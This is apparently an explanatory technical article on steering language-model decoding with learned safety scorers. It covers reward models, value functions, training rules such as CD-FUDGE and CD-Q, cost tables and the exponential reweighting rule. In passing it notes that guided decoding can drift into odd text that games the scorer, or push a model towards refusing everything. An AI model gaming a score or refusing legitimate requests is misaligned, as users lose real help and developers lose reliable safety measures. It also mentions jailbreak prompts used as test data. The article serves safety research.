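# Guiding language model decoding with learned safety scorers: methods, costs, and transfer to other models

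## What a safety scorer does while a model writes

Guided decoding controls what a language model writes without changing the model. The language model writes in small steps. At each step, or every few steps, a second model scores the possible continuations, and the decoding procedure (the program that turns the language model's predictions into text) favours those with better scores. When the aim is to avoid harmful text, the second model is called a safety scorer, and the model it guides is called the base model. Researchers also call this method controlled decoding, reward-guided text generation or inference-time alignment. Most of their tests use open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, or "weights", which are the numbers adjusted during training. The leading systems of 2026 are much larger, so results from these small models may not hold for them.

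### How a language model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, three candidates with logits of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decoding procedure then either draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, or takes the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. It appends the token to the text, and the model runs again. Before sampling, most procedures discard the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities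 add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.9.

The prefix is the prompt plus the part of the answer written so far. Ordinary decoding never deletes a token from it, and each new token changes the probabilities of everything after it. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sentence that begins "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where the next word might be "her" or "his". Neither word is offensive, but "her" is much more likely to lead to a description of violence. A useful safety scorer has to distinguish between the two words at that point, before any harmful text exists.

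### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

Many safety scorers start from a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a complete answer and outputs a single number. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people have marked the better answer. Anthropic's widely used HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") has 112,000 such pairs for training, labeled by crowd workers.

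To get from choices to scores, developers borrow the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons that also underlies chess ratings. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula predicts that people choose A about 82% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the annotator's actual choice. The loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose A, which changes the network little, and 1.70 if the annotator chose B, which changes it much more. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning on its own, and the formula doesn't define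 a threshold between safe and unsafe.

The resulting scores are noisy. The reward model in *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), trained from the open 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B, ranked the annotators' choice first in 74.58% of validation pairs. HH-RLHF also covers helpfulness and harmlessness together, so a high score can reflect helpfulness as easily as safety. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and it is a fairly loose proxy for safety.

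### Why a score for complete answers is not enough

Khanov and colleagues guided a language model in the obvious way, by using a reward model to score the unfinished answer, or prefix. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the reward model's training does not justify this. The Bradley–Terry loss constrains only the scores of complete answers, so a reward model can fit its data perfectly and still give prefixes arbitrary scores. In the paper's extreme example, the reward model gives every prefix a score of zero and scores only the complete answer correctly, so it would provide no guidance until the final token.

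That is a proof about what can happen, but real networks do generalise somewhat from complete answers to incomplete ones. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they do so by cutting both answers of each HH-RLHF pair to the same length and checking whether the reward model still scored the preferred one higher. It did so 57% of the time at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, where chance would give 50%. Even an ideal scorer would fall well short of 100%, because two answers can open in much the same way and a good opening can have a bad ending. Xie and colleagues also found that reward models agreed with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, their stand-ins for human judges, on more than 65% of truncated pairs. The reward models seem to assess the text written so far tolerably well, but they are poor at predicting how it will continue.

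*TreeBoN* (2024) tracked reward scores sentence by sentence on 100 prompts and found that they fluctuated so much that an answer with a low score midway could still finish with a very high one. By contrast, *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports that partial scores track final scores more closely as the answer grows, based on 50 prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Some of that rise is inevitable, since the reward model learned to score complete answers and a longer partial answer is closer to complete. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) found that reward scores were more accurate on segments that ended at points of high model uncertainty. These findings are of little help in the first few tokens, where changing direction takes the least computation.

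### The value function

The decoding procedure therefore needs a forecast. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) express it as a value function, which is the expected final score of the answer if the base model continues from the prefix as usual.

$$V(\text{prefix}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(\text{finished answer}) \mid \text{base model continues from prefix} \,\right]$$

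If the final score is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, V is just the probability that the finished answer will be safe. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use this version. One can estimate it by brute force. Let the base model finish the same prefix ten times; if seven of the ten continuations end safely, the estimate is V = 0.7. (Ten is a small sample, and the true value could easily be 0.5 or 0.85.)

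The value of a prefix is also the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Suppose only three tokens can come next:

| Next token | Base model's probability | V after this token | Probability under guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

With the probabilities in the base model's column, the average is 0.70. Shifting probability towards A, as in the last column, raises the average to 0.83, even if the base model writes the rest of the answer unaided. Guidance repeats such shifts throughout the answer.

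Estimating V by brute force is far too slow, because ten trial continuations for each of 20 candidate tokens at each of 200 positions would mean 40,000 extra continuations for a single answer. Developers therefore train a network, called a prefix scorer, to predict V directly from the prefix. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, this network is called a critic.

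V depends on the base model. The same prefix has a higher value when the model that will finish it is more likely to do so safely. The definition also assumes that the procedure commits to one prefix and returns one completion of it. Under that assumption, V is the best possible prefix score, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). A procedure that collects several finished answers and chooses among them later needs a different score, because how much another answer helps depends on the answers already collected.

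### KL divergence and best-of-N

A decoding procedure that cared only about V could score very well by refusing every request. It could also drift into strange text that the base model would almost never produce and that happens to get a high score, a danger that *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) describes. Researchers therefore track how far guidance moves the output away from the base model's own habits. Their usual measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For one token, with p the base model's probabilities and q the guided ones, it is

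$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{\text{tokens}} q \, \log \frac{q}{p}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. In the table above, it is 0.20. Always choosing A would raise the average value further, to 0.90, but would also raise the divergence to 0.69. The first 0.13 of extra safety raises the divergence by 0.20, and the next 0.07 raises it by another 0.49.

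KL divergence is a crude measure of damage to an answer because it includes harmless changes in wording as well as lost facts. It is useful because researchers can compute or bound it for very different methods and compare them on one scale.

The simplest of those methods is best-of-N. The base model writes N complete answers to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If each answer has a 0.7 chance of being safe, independently of the others, the chance that all four of four answers are unsafe is less than 1%, so a flawless scorer would almost always find a safe one. The divergence for the whole answer is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or 0.64 for N = 4. Best-of-N also avoids the trouble with prefixes because it scores only complete answers. However, the base model has to write N answers for each one the user reads, and the user has to wait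 until all of them are complete. Researchers use best-of-N as the standard baseline for testing more elaborate guidance.

### Fine-tuning and output filters

Developers have two more familiar ways to make a language model safer, and guidance shares parts with both.

Fine-tuning changes the language model's weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Lambert describes it, developers train a model to follow instructions, collect preference data, train a reward model, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. Developers no longer need the reward model after fine-tuning, so the language model runs at its normal speed, but as Einbinder and colleagues note, they must repeat the work whenever the objective or the base model changes. Guidance can use the same reward model as its scorer, but must run it for every answer. A developer can replace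 the scorer or reduce its influence in an afternoon. Developers can also combine the two methods, as Mudgal and colleagues did when they applied a prefix scorer to a model that had already gone through preference fine-tuning, without retraining the scorer.

An output filter is a classifier that checks a prompt or an answer and blocks it when the predicted risk is too high. It doesn't choose a replacement, so the user usually gets a canned refusal. Suppose someone asks how to store strong cleaning chemicals, and the answer is about to drift into how to combine them into a toxic gas. A filter would discard the whole answer, including the storage advice, whereas a prefix scorer would make the drift less likely and let the base model continue with storage. This advantage depends on the scorer detecting the drift in time. Tokenwise guidance, which changes the choice of each token, also needs access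 to the base model's next-token probabilities. Outside developers often have only partial access. When Liu and colleagues guided GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, they could see probabilities for only the top 100 tokens at each step.

### From toxicity to human preferences

The first widely cited systems steered an attribute of the text, such as its topic or tone. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) used a 345-million-parameter model to guide the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. The small model was trained to write under opposite labels, such as toxic and non-toxic. Bayes' rule converts the probabilities of each next token under the two labels into the probability that the text belongs to the wanted class. A year later, *DExperts* (Liu and colleagues, 2021) used two small models, an "expert" trained on harmless comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones, and raised the probability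 of tokens that were more likely under the expert. Liu and colleagues compared these systems on 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of prompts, against 22% with GeDi and 13% with the largest version of DExperts. GeDi's text was also much less fluent in this test, although Krause and colleagues had reported no loss of linguistic quality. The effect was smaller in human ratings than in the scores from the automatic toxicity classifier. When human raters compared single continuations, they judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse.

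*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) came closest to the later idea of a value function. It trained a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text would have the wanted attribute. It was tested on topic control, formality in translation, and completing couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets, but not on toxicity. The couplets best show the benefit of predicting ahead. In one example, seven syllables were already written and the tenth had to rhyme with "fear", so the system added "pretty" to make "clear" the tenth syllable. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) returned to toxicity and sentiment with a small reward model that also learned to score every prefix. It was used on LLaMA models of up to 65 billion parameters, well above the usual size for this field.

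From late 2023, researchers shifted the target of guidance to scores from reward models, which RLHF had made a standard part of building a chatbot. Mudgal and colleagues, who first posted their work in October 2023, trained prefix scorers on a reward for helpfulness and harmlessness and tied the method to the mathematics of RLHF. Khanov and colleagues followed in early 2024 with ARGS. They reported a 19.56% rise in average reward over greedy decoding, but they measured it with the same reward model that had guided the decoding, so some rise was almost guaranteed. Their comparison with GPT-4 as judge, in which ARGS won or tied 64.33% of the time, is better evidence. Researchers still use ARGS and best-of-N as baselines, for example in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026). Einbinder and colleagues have since narrowed the target from general preference to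 the probability that an answer is safe.

### Three practical questions

A developer who is considering a safety scorer has three things to find out.

Showing that guidance makes text safer requires a judge separate from the scorer that did the guiding, and a count of false interventions, which are changes to answers that would have been safe anyway. A higher score from the guiding scorer is not enough. Mudgal and colleagues themselves reported inconsistent effects on safety and urged "extreme caution" in applying alignment techniques to safety.

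What does it cost? The scorer runs while the user waits, sometimes on dozens of candidates for every token.

A large part of the case for guidance over fine-tuning is that a developer may be able to reuse the scorer when the base model changes. But the scorer may not transfer, because the value function describes one base model's likely continuations. FUDGE and GeDi also both required the scorer and the base model to split text into the same tokens.

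## Training a scorer to judge unfinished answers

A prefix scorer has to learn the value function, but no dataset lists the value of a prefix. People and classifiers judge finished answers, so the developer has to convert each judgement into training targets for every unfinished version of that answer. Before that, the developer has to decide what counts as safe, who or what will judge answers, which answers to judge, and whether the scorer will read text or the base model's internal numbers.

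### Labels and who supplies them

Einbinder and colleagues use the simplest labels, 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. Mudgal and colleagues instead used the logarithm of a probability from a classifier they had trained on HH-RLHF. The scale affects which prefixes look dangerous. Suppose one prefix leads half the time to an answer with a classifier probability of 0.99 and half the time to one with 0.01, while another prefix always leads to answers at 0.50. Both prefixes have a value of 0.50 on the probability scale, but on the logarithmic scale the mixed prefix has a value of −2.31 and the steady one −0.69, so an occasional very bad answer weighs much more. That is probably the right priority for safety, but extreme targets also make training noisier.

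Human judgement is the reference for all such labels, but it is slow to collect. The pairs in HH-RLHF record only which of two answers a person preferred, so one answer is marked as preferred even when both are harmful.

Einbinder and colleagues had a judge model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, label finished answers according to written instructions. A developer can rewrite such instructions quickly when the definition of safety changes, and can have the judge label every answer the base model writes. The weakness of their set-up is that the same model also graded the guided answers for harmlessness. If the judge regularly misses some kind of harm, the scorer learns to miss it too, and the problem won't show up in the test results.

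A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a language model built to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, and it could supply labels in the same way. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used Llama Guard 2 to grade answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. They don't say what labelled the scorer's training answers for that test, so it is unclear whether the scorer and Llama Guard 2 tended to make the same mistakes.

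### Which answers to label, and what the scorer reads

The easiest answers to obtain come from an existing preference dataset, because they have already been judged. But other models wrote them, and the value function needs to judge what this base model would write. Sampling new answers from the base model fixes this, but a reasonably well-behaved model produces few bad examples. In one of Einbinder and colleagues' tests, between 76% and 86% of unguided answers were safe, depending on the prompt set, so a scorer that always predicted "safe" would usually be right but useless for guiding decoding.

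They therefore trained with focal loss, which multiplies the loss on each prefix by a power of the probability that the scorer gave the wrong label. With an exponent of 2 and a score of 0.95, a prefix of a safe answer gets a weight of 0.05², or 0.0025, while a prefix of an unsafe answer gets 0.95², or about 0.90. This concentrates training on the unsafe answers that the scorer got wrong. The reweighting can also distort the scores, so a score of 0.8 may not mean an 80% chance of safety. Einbinder and colleagues added a penalty on large jumps between the scores of neighbouring tokens, partly to improve this calibration.

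A scorer that reads text is usually a small language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Liu, Li and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B. A scorer can instead read the base model's hidden states, the numbers that model computes internally for each token (4,096 numbers in Mistral-7B). For value-filtered decoding, Einbinder and colleagues put a small three-layer head on top of these hidden states. Its layer sizes imply about 34 million weights, or half a percent of Mistral-7B. The head can be small because the base model has already processed the text. It also depends completely on that base model, because another model's hidden states encode the text differently.

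### Three training rules on one short answer

Suppose a user asks about mixing bleach with ammonia, which releases a toxic gas, and each word of the answer is one token. The base model always begins with "You". Half the time it continues with "mustn't", which always leads to a safe answer. Otherwise it continues with "could" and ends with either "die" (60% of the time), which is a safe warning, or "try" (40%), which is unsafe. The true value is therefore 0.60 after "You could" and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.80 after "You". The training set contains the answer "You could try", labeled 0.

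**Reusing a full-answer reward model.** The developer uses an existing reward model without further training, setting V(prefix) = r(prefix). The reward model was trained only on complete answers such as "You could try", so a model that scores "You" at 0.10 and "You could" at 0.95 may fit its training data just as well as one that gives the true values of 0.80 and 0.60.

Rashid and colleagues ran a small test of how much this matters in practice. They took 40 pairs of human-written summaries and cut 30 of the pairs to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the full-length pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the truncated ones. These percentages are very rough because there were only about ten pairs at each length, and fewer after ties were removed, but they are in line with the 57% to 60% that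 Xie and colleagues found on much more data.

**Regressing every prefix on the final score.** Mudgal and colleagues adapted Yang and Klein's FUDGE to reward scores under the name CD-FUDGE. For an answer y with final score r(y), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\big(V_\theta(y_{1:t}) - r(y)\big)^2$$

where y₁:ₜ is the prompt plus the first t tokens of the answer, and V_θ is the scorer with weights θ. The answer "You could try" gives a target of 0 for all of its prefixes, including "You", whose true value is 0.80. The targets become right only when averaged over many answers. If the base model writes ten answers in exactly the expected proportions, eight are safe and two are unsafe, so the targets for "You" average 0.80. Five of the ten begin "You could", and three of those are safe, so the targets there average 0.60. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average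 of the targets, which is why the scorer ends up with the right numbers. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the base model wrote the training answers. On average, each training step then moves the weights in the same direction as training on the true values would.

The method is simple and applies one label to every prefix of an answer. A 200-token answer therefore provides 200 training examples, though they are far from independent. The targets are noisy because each one is 0 or 1 rather than a probability such as 0.80.

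**Averaging over the next token.** Reinforcement learning calls the link between a prefix's value and the average value one token later the Bellman equation. Mudgal and colleagues' second method, CD-Q, turns it into a training target:

$$\text{target}(y_{1:t}) = \begin{cases}\sum_{z}\pi(z \mid y_{1:t})\,V_\theta(y_{1:t}, z) & \text{if the answer continues}\\[4pt] r(y) & \text{if the answer is finished}\end{cases}$$

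Here z runs over all possible next tokens and π is the base model's probability for each. Suppose that early in training the scorer's estimates are 0.7 for "You could die" and 0.4 for "You could try". The target for "You could" is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58. If the estimates for "You mustn't" and "You could" are 0.9 and 0.5, the target for "You" is 0.70. The finished answer still has its label of 0 as a target. Training corrects the estimates backwards from the end of the answer. Once the scorer has learned the labels of the finished answers, the target for "You could" becomes 0.60, and after it has learned that, the target for "You" becomes 0.80.

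| Prefix | True value | Reward-model training | Prefix regression, this answer | Prefix regression, average of ten answers | CD-Q, early | CD-Q, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You" | 0.80 | no target | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| "You could" | 0.60 | no target | 0 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| "You could try" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CD-Q includes "die" in its calculation even though this answer continued with "try", so its targets are less erratic. The training answers can also come from any source, because the base model affects the targets through its next-token probabilities. However, the developer needs those probabilities throughout training, which rules out a base model that returns only text. The sum also covers the whole vocabulary, which is practical only if the scorer rates all next tokens at once. Because the targets depend on the scorer's own estimates, early mistakes can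 also feed into later targets. Mudgal and colleagues hold the target fixed during each update and note that a modified version of the procedure provably converges.

### Comparing truncated answers

Rashid and colleagues avoid the base model altogether. They keep the Bradley–Terry loss and the human preference pairs, but cut both answers to the same length i and assume that the opening of the preferred answer is also the better opening:

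$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y^{w}_{1:i}) - r_\theta(y^{l}_{1:i})\big)$$

In this formula, y^w is the preferred answer, y^l is the rejected one, and σ converts a score difference into a probability. Repeating this for many lengths trains the scorer on openings as well as on finished answers. With enough data, the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the probability that the people who labelled the dataset would prefer an answer beginning with one prefix to an answer beginning with the other.

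That probability depends on which continuations are in the dataset. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, give a counterexample to their own earlier method. Opening A begins the best possible answer and also two poor ones, and opening B begins a single mediocre answer. In the dataset's three comparisons, the best answer beats the mediocre one, and the mediocre one beats each of the poor ones. Opening A wins only one comparison out of three, so the scorer ranks it below B, although only A can lead to the best answer.

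The same paper also objects to the value function, arguing that the base model's poor continuations shouldn't lower the score of a promising opening, because guidance is supposed to improve on that model. Suppose opening A leads to answers with rewards of 6 and −6 equally often, while B always leads to 4. The value of A is 0, so guidance favors B even though A can lead to a 6. The paper proposes scoring each prefix by its best possible continuation instead, which means replacing the average in the Bellman equation with a maximum.

 

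For safety, this target works well only if guidance can reliably find the best continuation, which is difficult. In the bleach example, "You could" would get the full score of 1 because "You could die" is a safe ending, so the scorer would rate "could" and "mustn't" equally. If guidance failed at the last word, the user would get the unsafe answer. The average is the more cautious target when a bad ending is much worse than a dull one.

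The measured benefit of training on truncated pairs varies by task. On summaries written by GPT-2 Large, Rashid and colleagues' scorer reached an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for a reused full-answer reward model and 0.32 for CD-FUDGE, as measured by a separate reward model. On HH-RLHF dialogue with Llama-2-7B, the corresponding rewards were −0.88, −0.97 and −1.08 over 100 samples, and the differences were not statistically significant. Dialogue is closer to a safety application than summarization is, so the evidence for choosing truncated-pair training over the other methods remains weak for safety uses.

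### Keeping the value model from PPO

Some developers have already trained a prefix scorer without planning to use one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for the last stage of RLHF, trains a value model alongside the language model in order to judge which tokens helped. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, point out that developers usually discard this network afterwards or don't release it. Its target at step t is the return

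$$G_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,r_{t'}$$

where T is the last step and γ is a discount on later rewards. The reward r at each step is a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and the last step adds the score of the finished answer. With γ = 1, a prefix of an answer that will score 1 but incur further penalties of 0.3 has a target of 0.7. The value model therefore mixes the quality of the answer with its closeness to the original model. It also learns from the text of the model that PPO is training, so it suits the finished PPO model better than the base model that PPO started from.

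Liu, Cohen and colleagues used saved value models to guide PPO-trained models with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores several tokens ahead before choosing each one. Toxicity fell by 34% relative to ordinary sampling from the same PPO model. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, the guided chatbot's win rate among human raters was 5 percentage points higher. Because these gains combine the effects of the scorer and the search, a sentiment test gives a better idea of what the scorer adds partway through. Using the value model to guide the search token by token raised the success rate by 34 percentage points for positive sentiment and 26 for negative, while using it only to pick the best of 50 finished texts raised the rate little or not at all.

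A developer who runs PPO anyway only has to store the value model it trains to use it as a scorer. Other developers rarely have access to a value model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative that fits the language model directly to preference pairs, doesn't produce one.

### An accuracy check on finished answers

Mudgal and colleagues tested whether their prefix scorers could at least recognise the better of two finished answers. They used 1,500 pairs from HH-RLHF and compared the scorers with the reward model that supplied their training targets.

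| Accuracy on | Reward model | CD-FUDGE | CD-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs | 0.709 | 0.629 | 0.631 |
| Training pairs | 0.804 | 0.632 | 0.624 |

Guessing would give 0.5 on the test pairs. The reward model beat that by 0.209 and the prefix scorers by about 0.13, so the prefix scorers lost more than a third of the advantage of the reward model they learned from. With 1,500 pairs, the gap between the two prefix scorers is far too small to show that either is better.

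Mudgal and colleagues suspect the cause is noise in the training data. Another likely cause is that the prefix scorers were trained on the reward model's scores for Reddit conversations, not on the human labels. They therefore picked up the reward model's errors, added their own, and were then tested on a different kind of text. This would also explain why their accuracy was almost the same on the training and test pairs, since they had been trained on neither.

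The paper calls good performance on this check "necessary but not sufficient". Finished answers are the easiest case because there is nothing left to forecast, so a scorer that can't rank them is unlikely to rank unfinished ones well. But passing the check doesn't show that a scorer can judge prefixes. The reward model easily scores highest on it, even though its scores on prefixes can be arbitrary. The check can also miss differences that matter during guidance. In an experiment where the reward was the length of the answer, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's, and it did much worse when choosing among several short continuations. A more useful test would take prefixes of several lengths, have the base model finish each one many times, and compare the scorer's output with the average result.

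### Training on text written under guidance

Even a scorer that is accurate on the base model's text can fail in use, because guidance changes the text. If it works, the guided model reaches prefixes that the base model would seldom write, and the scorer has had little practice on them. Liu, Li and colleagues call this a distributional gap. Their method, Iterative Value Refinement, narrows it in two rounds:

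1. The base model writes four answers to each prompt. A reward model scores them, and the scorer learns by prefix regression.
2. The new scorer guides the base model while it writes four more answers to each prompt. The reward model scores these as well, and the scorer trains again on the new data.

After the second round, the scorer predicts how the answer will end if guidance continues, whereas the original value function assumes that the base model finishes without guidance. In the bleach example, if guidance raises the probability of "die" after "You could" from 60% to 90%, the value of that prefix rises from 0.60 to 0.90. This approach falls between averaging over the base model's possible endings and assuming the best one.

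Liu, Li and colleagues compared ways to train scorers with about 1 billion parameters. They used a Llama-3-8B base model for HH-RLHF dialogue and a 3-billion-parameter base model for summaries. The figures below are average rewards when the scorer chose among short blocks of text. Value augmented sampling (VAS), like CD-Q, uses estimates from later in a response as training targets for earlier prefixes.

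| Training method | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model reused unchanged | 2.1 | 3.55 |
| Prefix regression (FUDGE) | about 2.7 | 4.05 |
| VAS | about 2.7 | 4.15 |
| Four answers per prompt, one round | 2.8 | 4.25 |
| Four answers per prompt, two rounds | 3.1 | 4.3 |

Resampling under guidance raised the reward by 0.3 in dialogue but by 0.05 in summarisation. In dialogue, a third round raised it slightly, to 3.15, and a fifth answer per prompt also helped little. These rewards appear to come from the same reward model that labelled the training answers, so a comparison with GPT-4 as judge is better evidence. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the two-round method's answers to the base model's 77.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for prefix regression, 68.5% for VAS and 72.5% for DPO. Liu, Li and colleagues don't give a GPT-4 figure for one round, so it is unknown how much the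 second round contributed to the 77.5%.

They also trained scorers on 4,800 jailbreak prompts and tested them on 200 others from the same collection. Llama Guard 2 classified 96.1% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers as safe with the scorer, up from 92.9% without it, a difference of six or seven prompts out of 200. For a version of the model without safety training, the share rose from 65.3% to 86.2% with a scorer trained on its own answers. The larger gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But the test used the same family of attacks as the training and measured only safety, so a scorer that pushed the model towards refusing everything would also have done well.

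### The one-time training bill

The work consists of sampling answers, labelling them, training the scorer, and running any other models the training rule needs. Sampling is often the largest part. Liu, Li and colleagues used 10,000 prompts in their instruction-following experiment and sampled four answers per prompt in each of two rounds. That made 80,000 answers of up to 1,024 tokens, and a reward model had to score them all. The jailbreak scorer needed 38,400 answers by the same calculation. Rashid and colleagues sampled none because they cut up preference pairs that people had already labelled.

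| Scorer | Size | Training data and labels | Reported computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einbinder and colleagues, head on hidden states | about 34 million weights | answers labelled by an 8-billion-parameter judge | eight H200 GPUs for training and decoding together |
| Rashid and colleagues, DeBERTa-v3-large | about one-twentieth of Llama-2-7B | about 170,000 truncated summary pairs, human labels | about 2 hours on four RTX 6000 GPUs |
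| Rashid and colleagues, Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | truncated UltraFeedback pairs | settings, but no hours |
| Mudgal and colleagues, PaLM 2-XXS | not given | answers scored by a reward model | no GPU hours |
| Liu, Li and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | about 1 billion | eight answers per prompt, scored by a reward model | 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per batch, no GPU hours |

The only clear figure for GPU time is Rashid and colleagues' 8 GPU-hours, which covers just an extra pass over truncated pairs, starting from an already trained reward model. When they used as many truncated pairs as there were original pairs, training took about 4 GPU-hours and the average reward was 1.64. Using 1.5 times as many raised the reward to 2.32, and doubling or tripling the data brought no clear further gain.

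Training the 1-billion-parameter scorer takes about six operations per weight for each token, so two passes over 80,000 answers of maximum length would need roughly 10¹⁸ operations, or about an hour on one modern data-centre GPU. Sampling and scoring the answers would add to this, especially in the second round, when the scorer has to run while the model writes. Liu, Li and colleagues estimate that a training batch takes eight times as much compute as in ordinary prefix regression and half as much as in DPO. The eightfold figure matches four answers in each of two rounds.

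A 7- or 8-billion-parameter reward model costs more to train, but a developer may not have to train one. Liu, Li and colleagues labeled their instruction-following answers with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, so they didn't have to pay to train it. A developer who uses an existing reward model also accepts its makers' definition of a good answer.

Training a reward model also takes less memory than fine-tuning a language model of the same size. Rashid, Wu and colleagues note that PPO has to keep two additional models loaded and DPO one, while a reward model trains alone. Prefix regression and CD-Q lose part of this advantage because they need the base model to write answers or supply probabilities. At these sizes, the computing costs little either way. New human labels can easily cost more than the GPUs, and a developer whose safety policy differs from the one behind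 HH-RLHF will need some, if only to check that the judge model applies the policy correctly.

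## Using the score to choose the next words

A prefix scorer outputs a number, which the decoding procedure uses to choose text. The procedure can adjust the probability of every next token, compare short blocks of text, or compare finished answers. The method affects how good the scorer has to be and how soon the user sees any text.

### The exponential rule

Tokenwise guidance usually balances a high expected value after the next token against a small KL divergence from the base model. Let p(z) be the base model's probability for the next token z, V(z) the value of the prefix with z added, and q(z) the guided probability. Mudgal and colleagues choose q to maximise

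$$J(q) = \lambda \sum_z q(z)\,V(z) \;-\; \sum_z q(z)\,\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

The constant λ sets how much divergence a gain in value is worth. (Their version also subtracts the value of the current prefix, which is the same for every q and doesn't affect the choice.) The guided probabilities must add up to 1, so one adds the term μ(Σq(z) − 1), where μ is a constant that enforces this, and sets the derivative for each q(z) to zero:

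$$\lambda V(z) - \log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)} - 1 + \mu = 0$$

Solving for q(z) gives p(z) · exp(λV(z)) · exp(μ − 1). The last factor is the same for every token, so it only rescales the total to 1:

$$q^*(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\lambda V(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\lambda V(z')}}$$

J is strictly concave, so its maximum is unique. In practice, the procedure adds λV(z) to each token's logit and applies softmax as usual.

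Suppose a user asks how to deal with a wasp nest under the roof, and the answer so far is "You should". The base model's likeliest next word is "burn", which leads to a safe answer only 20% of the time. With λ = 2:

| Next word | Base probability | Value | Base probability × e^(2V) | Guided probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "burn" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| "call" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.81 | 0.54 |
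| "leave" | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

Guidance raises the expected value from 0.485 to 0.72, with a KL divergence of 0.23. J is 1.22 for the guided probabilities and 0.97 for the base model's. Always choosing "leave" would raise the expected value to 0.95, but it would also raise the divergence to 2.30 and lower J to −0.40.

The rule depends only on differences in value between tokens. "Call" starts out half as likely as "burn", but the value gap of 0.7 multiplies that ratio by e^1.4, or about 4, so "call" ends up twice as likely. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, which is convenient because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ, so a λ that suits one scorer may be far too strong for another. The rule makes bad tokens less likely but doesn't exclude them. "Burn" still comes up about one time in four, and ruling it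 out would require a hard threshold.

### The best next token and the best answer

RLHF has a similar objective for whole answers, which is to maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for KL divergence. *EXACT* (2026) shows that the same derivation gives each answer y a probability proportional to p(y) · exp(λr(y)), where r(y) is the answer's final score. Applying the exponential rule token by token does not produce answers with these probabilities.

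To reach the whole-answer optimum one token at a time, the procedure has to add up p(y) · exp(λr(y)) over every answer that begins with each candidate token. As *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows, this amounts to

$$\pi^*(z) \;\propto\; p(z)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,e^{\lambda r} \mid \text{base model continues after } z\,\big]$$

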